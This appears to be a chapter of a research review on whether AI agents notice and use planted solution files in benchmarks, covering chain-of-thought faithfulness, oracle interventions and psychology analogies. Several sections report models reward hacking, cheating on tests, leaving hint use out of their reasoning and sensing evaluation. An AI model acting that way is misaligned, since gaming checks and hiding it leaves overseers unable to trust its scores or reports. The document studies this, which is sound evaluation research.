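The judge could only classify what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may omit things that affect its actions. Researchers usually test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

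Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which a model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model that matters most here, gpt-oss-120b, came second with 84.9%, but its rate was only 16.7% when the hint was a claim that it had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. Over the same 10,276 influenced cases, one judging method gave an average rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%, which is a reason for caution about any study with a single judge.

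Some influences leave no written trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 11.8% of the cases where models followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that an unmentioned hint works as a slight bias that builds up silently. A solution file that influenced an agent in this way would not fit neatly into any of the four explanations, because it would affect the agent's work without the agent considering it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even if that is right, it doesn't help the judge study, because faithful reasoning could then also leave out a file the agent had noticed.

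These rates don't transfer directly to Engländer and colleagues' runs. Hint studies count only cases where the model followed the hint, so they leave out cases where it noticed the hint and rejected it without saying so, which is the equivalent of an agent declining a solution. As a rough guide, though, if gpt-oss-120b wrote down its refusals at its average rate for hints, the 4.9% on Terminal-Bench would correspond to about 6% of runs, or about 29% at its rate for the earlier-conversation hint.

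One of Young's results favours Engländer and colleagues. Models most often acknowledged the hint that was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, mentioning it in 79.4% of the cases where it influenced their answer. So models tend to mention improper information when they use it, and they might also mention it when they decline to use it.

The absence of suspicion is harder to explain by the model's failure to write it down. The judge classified roughly 4,950 runs by gpt-oss-120b. If the model had suspected a trap in 1% of them and written this down only one time in six, the judge should still have found about eight cases. The model must therefore suspect a trap very rarely or almost never write it down when it does.

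Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes it more plausible that the agent declined the information. It describes a method for translating a model's internal activations into text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The explanations indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never said so. In real conversations, it was below 1%.

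The method sometimes invents details, and Anthropic advises reading its output for themes rather than individual claims. An agent can also suspect that it is being tested without suspecting that a particular file is a trap. Nobody has published the method's output for gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 on these runs. Still, an agent that believes it is being tested has an obvious reason not to use an answer key, and it may never mention this in its reasoning.

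### Does more reasoning rule out refusal?

Engländer and colleagues found that agents interact with the information they discover more often as reasoning effort rises, a pattern they argue deliberate avoidance would not produce. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the information in 18% of runs with a discovery at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest.

The reply works fairly well against the explanation that the agent was suspicious. An agent that thinks longer has more time to wonder why a complete solution is in its directory, so fear of a trap should, if anything, lower the rate. The reply is weaker against the explanation that the agent had scruples, because further thought can also remove them. The Terminal-Bench prompt instructs the agent to investigate every file, and an agent that reasons at length is more likely to recall this instruction and conclude that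 opening the file is fine. Considering whether an action is proper also doesn't reliably prevent it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The reply also covers only the runs that changed. It doesn't explain why, even at the highest reasoning setting, the agent still passed over the solution in most of the runs where it found one. On AppWorld, the rate stays near zero at every reasoning setting, so there is almost no change for the reply to explain.

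Terminal-Bench provides a better argument against refusal. An agent only has to open `solution.sh` to count as interacting with it. An agent with scruples could read the file, as its instructions require, and then do the work itself, and a suspicious agent could read the script without running it. To avoid interacting, an agent would have to refuse even to look at the file, despite an explicit order to do so.

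The other two benchmarks lack that instruction, and on AppWorld the command exists only to return the solution. All three prompts also tell the agent that it will be graded and that it must complete the task "all by yourself". The sentence containing that phrase goes on to rule out asking the user for help, which is the natural meaning, but a model might think it also rules out using a ready-made answer. Refusal is therefore a more serious possibility on AppWorld and SWE-Bench than on Terminal-Bench.

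### Agents that do take the answer

Since 2025, evaluators have reported many cases of agents using answers they were not supposed to see, which suggests that agents do not generally avoid ready-made answers on principle. The organizers of Terminal-Bench now give a score of zero to runs in the benchmark's second version that exploit loopholes, most commonly by finding solutions on the internet.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. On another task, it often wrongly assumed that someone had supplied the answers, and wrote code to read them. This is almost the reverse of the AppWorld result, because the agent looked for answers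 that did not exist.

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. It had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

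A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals cheating, but not always. METR reviewed a sample of o3's private reasoning with OpenAI's help and found that o3 openly discussed its cheating. AISI tested newer models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026 and found that they often did not reason about their cheating in writing. When asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. If models can exploit an answer without writing about it, they can presumably also notice one and choose not to use it without mentioning it.

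Whether an act counts as cheating depends partly on the definition. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. Its parent agency, NIST, explains that cheating in this sense need not break any explicit rule. By that standard, an agent that ran `solution.sh` in an ordinary evaluation would be cheating, but Engländer and colleagues would count the same act as environmental curiosity. Training a model not to cheat might well reduce its environmental curiosity too, though none of these studies tests this.

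### Model, pressure or kind of information?

Part of the difference comes from the models. The most striking reports of exploitation concern o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude, none of which Engländer and colleagues tested. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an online solution and one of o3 doing so, but none for the other models it tested. Superconductor, a software company, found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 pieces of work by Grok 4.5, which included copying a finished version of the feature it was supposed to write. The company had seen little of this in the agents it tested earlier.

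Greater capability doesn't seem to explain the cheating. All five models in AISI's study attempted to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI thinks training methods matter more.

The same model can also behave very differently across settings. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed this way on 76% of one set of tasks based on SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of shorter programming problems. The scaffolds also differed, so the kind of task may not account for the whole gap.

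Pressure contributes to the cheating. These agents had no honest way to pass, and they received feedback on failed attempts. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on another SWE-bench set fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. But in solution injection, the agent can attempt the task honestly, and it usually sees the file before it has failed at anything.

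But models also use leaked answers to problems they could solve without them. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a check of the model's multi-agent runs on BrowseComp flagged 11 problems solved by unintended means. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right.

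Instructions also matter, which is the closest thing to evidence on permission. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. The strict prompt instructed it not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. METR had less success with o3. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt. When METR asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, the figure was 95%, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The difference is only three runs, so the request probably had no effect.

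Scruples, or at least obedience, can therefore stop one model almost completely and have no effect on another. Neither experiment shows which kind of model gpt-oss-120b is. A direct test would inject the same solution under three prompts: one that permits the agent to use whatever it finds, one that forbids this, and one that does neither. Engländer and colleagues report no such comparison.

The kind of information may be the most important factor. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the whole scoring function, which may have primed it to think of ways around it. Tests and scoring code define success, so an agent has a reason to examine them, and the decoy test files that Destefanis and Aste planted attracted agents in 80% of runs. A solution script, by contrast, isn't a normal part of a programmer's work. Many exploits also begin with the agent searching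 for an answer, whereas the agents in Engländer and colleagues' study came across one they weren't looking for. The same agent may well be good at finding shortcuts it searches for and poor at noticing ones it comes across by chance.

The rates on the two sides are also closer than the headlines suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI attributes a successful solution to cheating in at least 0.1% of its records, mostly through looking up newer versions of the code. In Engländer and colleagues' study, 5.9% to 17.4% of runs on the same benchmark included an interaction with the injected file. CAISI's figure is a lower bound and counts only successes, and the answers were harder for its agents to reach. Still, reports of exploitation record when an agent took an answer but seldom how often it left one unused.

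## Oracle interventions: supplying the step the agent leaves out

An agent's written reasoning often doesn't show why it left a file unopened. An evaluator can learn more from an oracle intervention, an experimental condition in which they supply something the agent would normally have to find, notice or decide for itself, and then watch what changes. The name comes from computer science, where an oracle is an imaginary device that returns correct answers without computing them. An evaluator can play that role because they already have the solution and, when they planted it, know where it is.

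People who give an agent real work usually don't know which file matters, so they can't point the agent to it. Oracle interventions are therefore for diagnosis, and an agent can't be expected to score as well in ordinary use as it does with one.

### Four things an evaluator can supply

| What the evaluator supplies | Example | What the agent no longer has to do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
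| Content | Paste the solution into the task prompt | Find the file, see its relevance and open it | How much does the information help an agent that has it? |
| A cue to attend | Ask whether anything seen so far could be relevant | Think of reviewing what it has seen | Can the agent pick out the relevant item when someone prompts it to look? |
| An order to use | Tell the agent to run `solution.sh` | Judge the file's relevance and decide whether to use it | Can the agent carry out the action, and does success follow? |
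| A means of checking | Provide tests that a correct answer passes | Work out for itself whether an attempt succeeded | Does the agent fail because it can't tell that it has gone wrong? |

Giving the agent the file's content skips the most stages, because the agent only has to use it successfully. A cue skips the fewest, because the agent still has to recognise which observation matters, open the file and use it. An order that names the file also tells the agent that the file exists, but the agent must still find and run it.

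A way to check solutions does not help the agent reach the file. It matters later, when the agent can use it to test a solution it doubts or to learn that its own approach has failed and it needs another.

Many interventions combine more than one kind of help. "You may find `solution.sh` useful" is a cue, but it also contains a little content, the file's name. Other mixed interventions include telling an agent that its environment has changed and loading a file of instructions into its history whether or not it asks. When a mixed intervention improves the result, the evaluator doesn't know which part helped.

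### What the information is worth

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, supplied content on a large scale to find out which kinds of information matter most to agents that repair software. They used 1,243 tasks from three benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. Each task comes with a reference repair and a set of tests, and from these they extracted five "signals":

- *Edit location* is the list of places in the code that the reference repair changes.
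- *Execution context* is the chain of functions that leads to the fault, with the surrounding code.
- *API usage* is the set of functions that the repair calls, with their definitions.
- *Reproduction tests* fail on the faulty code and pass once the repair is right.
- *Regression tests* pass already and must still pass afterwards.

The researchers added a signal to the end of the user's prompt, usually attributed to a "colleague", and told the agent to trust it fully. The table shows the resulting success rates as percentages. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does.

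| Task type | No signal | Regression tests | Edit location | API usage | Execution context | Reproduction tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 23.2 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 39.8 | 67.3 |
| New features | 13.3 | 15.6 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 59.5 |
| Refactoring | 28.4 | 29.9 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 70.4 |

Reproduction tests help most and regression tests least on every type of task, while the order of the other three signals varies. With all five signals, agents solved at least 97% of tasks in each of the four model-benchmark pairings tested.

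These figures measure how much the information helps an agent that is given it and told to rely on it. We can't tell from them whether the agent would have looked for the information, because the prompt already supplies it. The edit-location prompt even tells the agent to edit every listed place and no others, so it gives the agent both information and an instruction.

The value of a signal also depends on which other signals the agent has. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench-Pro, GPT-5 had a success rate of 29.1% with edit locations and regression tests, but 80.0% with edit locations and reproduction tests. Li and colleagues suggest that test results help the model work out how to change the code at a location it has been given.

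Much of the large gain from giving agents reproduction tests reflects a lack of capability. When Li and colleagues told agents to write these tests, the agents fully reproduced the problem only 20.5% of the time. Another 55.5% of the time, their tests missed some cases, and the rest of the time they failed to reproduce the problem or didn't know how to run the code. So an evaluator who gave an agent a good reproduction test and saw its success rate on bug fixes rise by 44 points could not conclude from this alone that the agent simply hadn't bothered to write one.

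A further experiment supports this reading. On 100 tasks from each benchmark, one run extracted a signal and a second run attempted the repair using whatever the first had found. When a stronger model did the extracting, reproduction tests raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points. When the weaker model did both jobs, no signal raised it by more than 4. Ordering a model to produce the information first is close to forcing the missing step, and here it achieved little. (For reproduction tests this is partly because the standard prompt already tells the agent to write a script that reproduces the error.)

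Solution injection avoids this problem by placing a complete solution one command away. If the agent doesn't open it, the difficulty of producing the information can't explain the failure.

*ORACLE-SWE* also provides some evidence about how much it helps to give an agent a way to check its work. Regression tests are almost purely a means of checking, since the agent gets only a command and a list of tests that must keep passing. They raised success by only 1.5 to 6 points, but they check whether the repair damages other features, not whether it works. Reproduction tests do check whether it works, but they also reveal exactly what the task requires, which the original problem report often leaves vague. When the researchers replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the contribution fell by only 4%. They take this as evidence that the clearer requirements account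 for most of the benefit. If so, reproduction tests, the most valuable signal in the study, help more by specifying the task than by letting the agent check its repair.

### A general, a tumour and a hint

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying people long before it arose with agents. A student who fails to apply something she has learned may be unable to apply it, or may not have realized it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, distinguished between these explanations by giving participants a hint.

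Their test was the psychologist Karl Duncker's "radiation problem". A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy it, but they would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither the tumour nor the tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so their effects add up only where they meet. Few people think of this without help.

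Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to converge on the fortress at the same time. In an experiment where participants could reread the story and were told to use it, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of those without a story.

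Two experiments later, 27 students memorised three stories for what they took to be a memory test, with the general's story in the middle, before attempting the radiation problem. Twelve of them read an extra sentence telling them that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which story or how it was connected. Eleven of these twelve found the solution, compared with three of the fifteen who didn't read the sentence. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they hadn't considered the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the connection and used it without the hint.

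Memory doesn't explain the difference. Gick and Holyoak divided the general's story into 43 statements. The students with the hint had recalled about 32 of them on average, and those without it nearly 34.

The hint prompted people to pay attention but contained hardly any information. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe such a hint as removing only the step of noticing. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), comparing people with and without the hint became a common way to study retrieval, the step of calling up relevant knowledge. If people do much better with the hint, retrieval was the difficult part.

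The last experiment in the 1980 paper comes closer to the situation of an agent that comes across a solution while working. Twenty students spent ten minutes on the radiation problem, stopped to read and recall the general's story, and then returned to the problem. Another 17 read the story first. In both groups, anyone who hadn't used the story was eventually told to try it.

| When students found the solution | Story first (17 students) | Story during the problem (20 students) |
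|---|---|---|
| Before reading the story | – | 2 |
| After the story, without a hint | 7 | 7 |
| Only after the hint | 6 | 6 |
| Never | 4 | 5 |

Having the problem in mind while reading the story didn't help people notice the connection. Ten other students followed the same procedure but read an irrelevant story. One had solved the problem before reading the story, and none of the other nine solved it afterwards, so a break and another attempt can't account for the successes in the table.

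Because the same people tried before and after the hint, this design shows which failures the hint fixed. Of the 21 students who hadn't found the solution before the hint, 12 found it afterward and 9 still didn't. Failure to notice the story's relevance is a good explanation for the 12, but at best an incomplete one for the 9, who couldn't use the story even when told to. An evaluator who reports only that a hint raised the average success rate can easily overlook people like those 9.

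Gick and Holyoak concluded that failing to notice a story's relevance may be one of the main obstacles to using it. They added that a memory test encourages people to store a story's exact wording, and that a hint may cause them to go back and represent it more abstractly. In that case the hint would both point to the story and prompt some of the mental work that makes it usable.

### How robust are the hint results?

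Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001), summarising the 1980 paper and its 1983 sequel, report that about 10% of participants solved the problem without a story and about 30% with one, and that roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped significantly. Without the hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

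How often people notice without a hint that something they know applies to a problem depends on what they know and how it resembles the problem. Catrambone and Holyoak point out that beginners in statistics or programming often use worked examples without prompting. Spontaneous use is much rarer when the example comes from a different field and differs on the surface, such as a military story that could help solve a medical problem.

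In their follow-up paper, *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to get more people to notice the analogy on their own. Asking people to summarise the story didn't help much, nor did adding a statement of the underlying principle. Giving them two stories with the same solution worked better. People who described what the two stories had in common often arrived at the general principle, and the better they stated it, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem. Catrambone and Holyoak report that two stories led to more solutions than one, both before the hint and in total. Noticing without a hint therefore depends partly on how well someone has understood the material, which makes it look more like a capability than the hint experiments alone would suggest.

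Timing may matter as well. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles and later let them come across relevant cues without mentioning any connection. After seeing the cues, people went back and solved puzzles they had previously failed more often than after unrelated tasks. This is more encouraging than the 1980 result for students who read the story midway, and the two results are not entirely consistent. However, an agent that lists its directory at the start sees the solution before it has become stuck.

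### Production deficiency

Developmental psychologists supplied a different missing step in studies of rehearsal, which is repeating things to oneself to remember them. Young children often don't rehearse. This may be because rehearsal wouldn't help them, or because it would help but they don't think to do it.

Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967), in *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task*, asked first-graders to remember pictures over a short delay. An experimenter watched the children's lips for signs that they were repeating the names. Children who did so on their own remembered more than those who didn't. The experimenter then got the non-rehearsers to whisper the names, and their recall rose to about the level of the spontaneous rehearsers. When these children could later choose whether to rehearse, more than half stopped.

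Psychologists call this pattern a production deficiency. The child would benefit from the strategy but doesn't produce it at the right time. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* contrasts it with a mediational deficiency, in which the child produces the right words at the right time but benefits less from them than an older child would. In that study, preschoolers encouraged to rehearse between seeing the pictures and recalling them remembered more, so at least some of their difficulty was in production.

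Telling the two apart requires measuring both whether the child carried out the strategy and whether it improved the result. If a child is told to rehearse and recall stays the same, the result points to a mediational deficiency only if the child did rehearse. Otherwise, the instruction failed and the experiment didn't test the strategy. For agents, the interaction rate is the first measurement and the pass rate is the second.

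A production deficiency can also be more or less severe. *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children* (1968) reports an experiment in which 40 kindergarteners and 40 first-graders could use a nonverbal aid on a memory task. Half of each group received a weaker suggestion to use it and half a stronger one. More first-graders than kindergarteners used the aid spontaneously, and the kindergarteners needed the stronger suggestion. The strength of the suggestion needed is therefore evidence of how severe the deficiency is, which is a reason to try interventions of different strengths.

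Production deficiency is a hypothesis that has to be tested in each case, and it can be wrong. In 1977 Torgesen suggested that pupils with learning disabilities could do satisfactory work but approached it too passively. Mellard and Alley tested this in *Production Deficiency vs. Processing Dysfunction* by giving such pupils and matched classmates a learning task under several arrangements of rewards and penalties. The results didn't support Torgesen's account and pointed instead to deficits in how the pupils processed information.

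### Five conditions on Terminal-Bench

Engländer and colleagues used the same approach with gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, on Terminal-Bench. They compared the ordinary solution-injected setup with four oracle interventions. The table also shows the result without any solution for reference. All rates are percentages of runs.

| Condition | What the evaluator supplies | `solution.sh` present? | interaction@1 | pass@1 |
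|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solution anywhere (reference) | Nothing | No | – | 44.50 |
| 1. Baseline | Only the file itself | Yes | 37.12 | 55.88 |
| 2. Request to reflect at discovery | A cue | Yes | 53.33 | 60.00 |
| 3. Solution in the agent's first thought | Content | No | – | 61.67 |
| 4. Solution in the task prompt | Content | No | – | 76.25 |
| 5. Order to find and run the file | An order | Yes | 95.00 | 81.67 |

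None of the conditions adds a way to check. The baseline prompt already instructs the agent to investigate every file it discovers, so the baseline isn't quite free of intervention. The cue and the specific order to run `solution.sh` supplement that general instruction.

The number of runs seems to differ between conditions. The baseline figures fit the usual ten attempts at each of 80 tasks, since 297 interactions in 800 runs make 37.12%. But no whole number of interactions in 800 runs makes 53.33%, and the pass rates in conditions 3 and 5 don't fit 800 runs either. Three attempts per task, or 240 runs, would fit the figures for all four interventions. If so, the intervention results are noticeably less precise than the baseline.

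When `solution.sh` first appeared on the agent's screen, the researchers sent it a message in the user's name, telling it to think over what it had seen and consider whether anything there might bear on its task. Like the hint in the radiation experiments, the message doesn't identify the useful item, but its timing is a clue because it arrives just after the file appears.

The interaction rate rose by 16 points, far too much to attribute to chance even with 240 runs. The message comes only after the agent discovers the file, so it can't affect whether that happens. If the discovery rate stayed at the baseline's 81%, the agent interacted with the solution in about 66% of the runs in which it received the message, compared with 46% of baseline runs with a discovery. The message would then have led the agent to interact with the file in a little over a third of the runs in which it would otherwise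 have ignored it. In the rest, the agent had just seen a complete solution and been asked to think about what it had seen, but still didn't open it.

The pass rate rose by only 4 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the true effect on success could be zero. An agent that reflects may also open the file, read it and continue with its own approach.

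**The solution as the agent's own thought.** In condition 3 the researchers wrote the complete solution into the agent's first step of reasoning, to simulate an agent that had thought of the perfect plan itself. Because the environment contained no `solution.sh`, the result should be compared with the 44.50% that the model achieves without any solution, which makes the gain about 17 points. A reader of the paper's table might instead compare it with the baseline, which gives a gain of only 6 points.

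**The solution in the task prompt.** Condition 4 supplied the same content as part of the user's task, again with no file in the environment. The gain over 44.50% was about 32 points, nearly twice the gain when the content appeared among the agent's own thoughts. Perhaps the model gives more weight to what a user tells it. The difference may also come from the scaffold, since some scaffolds discard earlier reasoning as a run goes on. If this one did, the solution in the agent's thoughts would have disappeared after the first step, whereas a task prompt stays in view throughout. Engländer and colleagues compared keeping earlier reasoning with discarding it in a separate experiment.

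Even with the full solution in the prompt, nearly a quarter of runs failed. The agent had to carry out the solution itself and could have made mistakes, or it may sometimes have preferred another approach. Li and colleagues made the latter less likely by telling their agents to trust what they received.

In condition 5, the file was back in the working directory, and the task prompt told the agent to look for it and execute it. The agent interacted with the file in 95% of runs and passed in 81.67%, the highest pass rate of the five conditions. In at least 13% of runs, then, the agent interacted with the file and still failed, although following the solution is supposed to guarantee success. It may have interrupted the script or changed something afterwards. In the other 5% of runs, it never referred to the file in a command, despite being told to execute it.

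The order produced the missing behaviour almost every time, and the result improved greatly. Psychologists would call this pattern a production deficiency, with little sign of a mediational deficiency.

Engländer and colleagues emphasise that the pass rate rises steadily as the solution becomes more explicit, and conclude that "the capability to use the information is not the bottleneck". They argue that agents can follow a solution when a prompt directs them to it, and that a general nudge makes them more curious, but that they lack a spontaneous trigger to investigate what they see. That conclusion assumes that the interventions supplied little more than a trigger, which is open to dispute.

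## Does it follow that agents are able but not disposed?

Spelled out, the argument that Engländer and colleagues make runs as follows:

1. Agents often see the solution and don't open it.
2. When an evaluator gives them the solution or tells them to use it, they succeed much more often.
3. The evaluator's help changes only whether the agent attends to the solution.
4. So the agent has the ability and lacks the disposition.

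Gick and Holyoak's inference from their hint had the same form.

The safest of these claims is that agents often leave the solution unopened, because the gap between discovery and interaction appears with every model on every benchmark. Part of the gap on Terminal-Bench may exist because the text search undercounts interactions, but that does not explain the gap on AppWorld.

A better objection is that other agents may behave differently. In *SEAR* (2026), language models write control programs for simulated robots. Claude Opus read files describing the simulated objects or scenes without being asked. It did this in 54% to 88% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and Kimi-k3 did it in 23%. The rules allowed this, and it helped. But a programmer has an obvious reason to read a description of the object a robot must pick up, and no particular reason to expect a finished solution. The result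 therefore doesn't contradict Engländer and colleagues, but it is a reason to limit the argument to the agents they tested.

### How often does opening the solution lead to success?

The pass rate depends both on how often the agent opens the solution and on how well it does afterwards. A little algebra separates the two. Let $i$ be the interaction rate out of all runs, $p$ the pass rate without any injected solution, and $q$ the pass rate in runs with an interaction. If runs without an interaction succeed at the usual rate $p$, then

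$$\text{pass rate} = i\,q + (1-i)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = p + \frac{\text{pass rate} - p}{i}.$$

The fraction on the right is the gain per interaction. For gpt-oss-120b in the baseline condition on Terminal-Bench, the injected solution raised the pass rate by 11.4 points, and the agent interacted with it in 37.1% of runs. The gain per interaction is therefore about 31 points, and $q$ is about 75%. The table applies the same calculation to other published results, with the gain in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

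| Agent and condition | $i$ | $p$ | Pass rate | Gain per interaction | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench** | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b, baseline | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 | 31 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, request to reflect | 53.3 | 44.5 | 60.0 | 29 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-120b, order to run the file | 95.0 | 44.5 | 81.7 | 39 | 84 |
| GLM-4.7, baseline | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 | 35 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 27.9 | 27.5 | 47.9 | 73 | 101 |
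| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 11.1 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 110 | 129 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 6 | 52 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 7 | 70 |
| Command A, fine-tuned on software repair | 21.5 | 34.1 | 42.7 | 40 | 74 |

The first three rows support the argument. Once gpt-oss-120b opens the solution, it succeeds about three-quarters of the time or more, whether it opened the file unaided, after a request to reflect, or because it was told to. The decomposition also explains why the request to reflect raised the pass rate by only 4 points. The request raised the interaction rate by 16 points, and each interaction raises the chance of passing by 31 points, so the pass rate should rise by about 5 points.

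The order raised the pass rate by 26 points. If $q$ had stayed at 75%, opening the file in 95% of runs would have produced a pass rate of about 74%, so roughly 18 of the 26 points come from opening it more often. The other 8 come from doing better after opening it. Perhaps agents given the order ran the script, while others only read it. The difference in $q$ may also be chance, since its baseline value has a standard error of about 6 points even if every run is independent.

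### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the runs in which the agent opened the file were no easier or harder than the rest. That is doubtful, because the agent opens the file far more often on some tasks than on others. If it tends to look around when the directory is small and the task is simple, the remaining runs are harder than average and pass less often than $p$, so the true $q$ is higher than the calculated one. If it mostly turns to the file when a task is going badly, the true $q$ is lower.

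The gain per interaction doesn't depend on this assumption, only on the file having no effect on runs without a recorded interaction. It is the difference between how often the runs with an interaction passed and how often the same runs would have passed without the file, however easy or hard they were. Under the order, the assumption hardly matters even for $q$. Only 5% of runs had no interaction, so $q$ must lie between 81% and 86% however many of those runs passed. This is the best evidence in the study that gpt-oss-120b can use the solution.

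The impossible values of 101% and 129% show that the calculation is unreliable elsewhere. If an agent reads the solution without typing its name, the formula attributes the resulting success to the recorded interactions, which makes $q$ too high. Sampling error may explain more of the excess. At medium and low reasoning, the pass rates without a solution correspond to 22 and 15 successes on 80 tasks. The paper gives no results over ten attempts for these settings, so each rate may come from a single attempt per task. At an interaction rate of 11%, any error in $p$ becomes about eight times larger in $q$. For gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, where the interaction rate is 0.5%, the formula gives a $q$ above 500%.

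The result for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench is a more serious problem for the argument. The model's $q$ is about 52%, hardly above the 45.9% it achieves without any solution. If it had used the file as successfully as it did on Terminal-Bench, its pass rate would have been about 51%, not 46.9%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of four points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that when the same agent ran ten times over the 500 SWE-Bench tasks, its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations were roughly 1 to 2 points, and averaging ten runs cuts them by about two-thirds. But gpt-oss-120b's one-point gain may well be due to chance. According to a power analysis described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a one-point gain on this benchmark takes about 36 runs over all the tasks, and Engländer and colleagues made ten. Their SWE-Bench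 results therefore don't establish that opening the file helped this model.

The best reply is that the model may have opened the file mainly on easy tasks. If those runs would have passed 69% of the time anyway, the true $q$ would be 75% and the other runs would have a pass rate of 41%, which is quite possible. The files seem usable, because the Command A model fine-tuned on software repair gained about 40 points per interaction on the same benchmark. Engländer and colleagues could settle part of the question by counting how many runs with an interaction passed in their existing records, and more of it by instructing gpt-oss-120b to run the file on SWE-Bench, which they didn't try.

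### Why doesn't the order produce a perfect score?

The agent opens the solution in 95% of runs but passes only 81.67% of them. If following the solution guaranteed success, the pass rate should be higher. One explanation is that the agent sometimes misuses the solution, which would count against its ability. Another is that some solutions fail even when followed correctly, because the tasks themselves are faulty.

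According to the Terminal-Bench website, people verified the solution to each of the original 80 tasks. Later versions show that such checks don't always stay valid. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) audited version 2.0 and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 43% of the defective tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment was at fault, for example because it allowed too little memory or time. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight tasks in which at least one valid approach, in some cases the reference solution, could not reliably finish within the resource limits. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in a still later version, run in its environment, the reference solution failed the task's tests on 22 of 66 tasks.

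Engländer and colleagues used the first version, so none of these counts applies directly, but their results show signs of a similar ceiling. GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and one of the three fine-tuned Command A models each passed 68 of the 80 solution-injected tasks (85.0%) at least once in ten attempts, and no other agent in their tables did better. That Command A model opened the solution at least once on 75 tasks, so it never passed at least seven of the tasks where it had done so. Perhaps about a dozen tasks can't be passed in this set-up, in which case 81.67% is close to the best possible score. But nobody has published which tasks each model passed, and the matching totals could be a coincidence.

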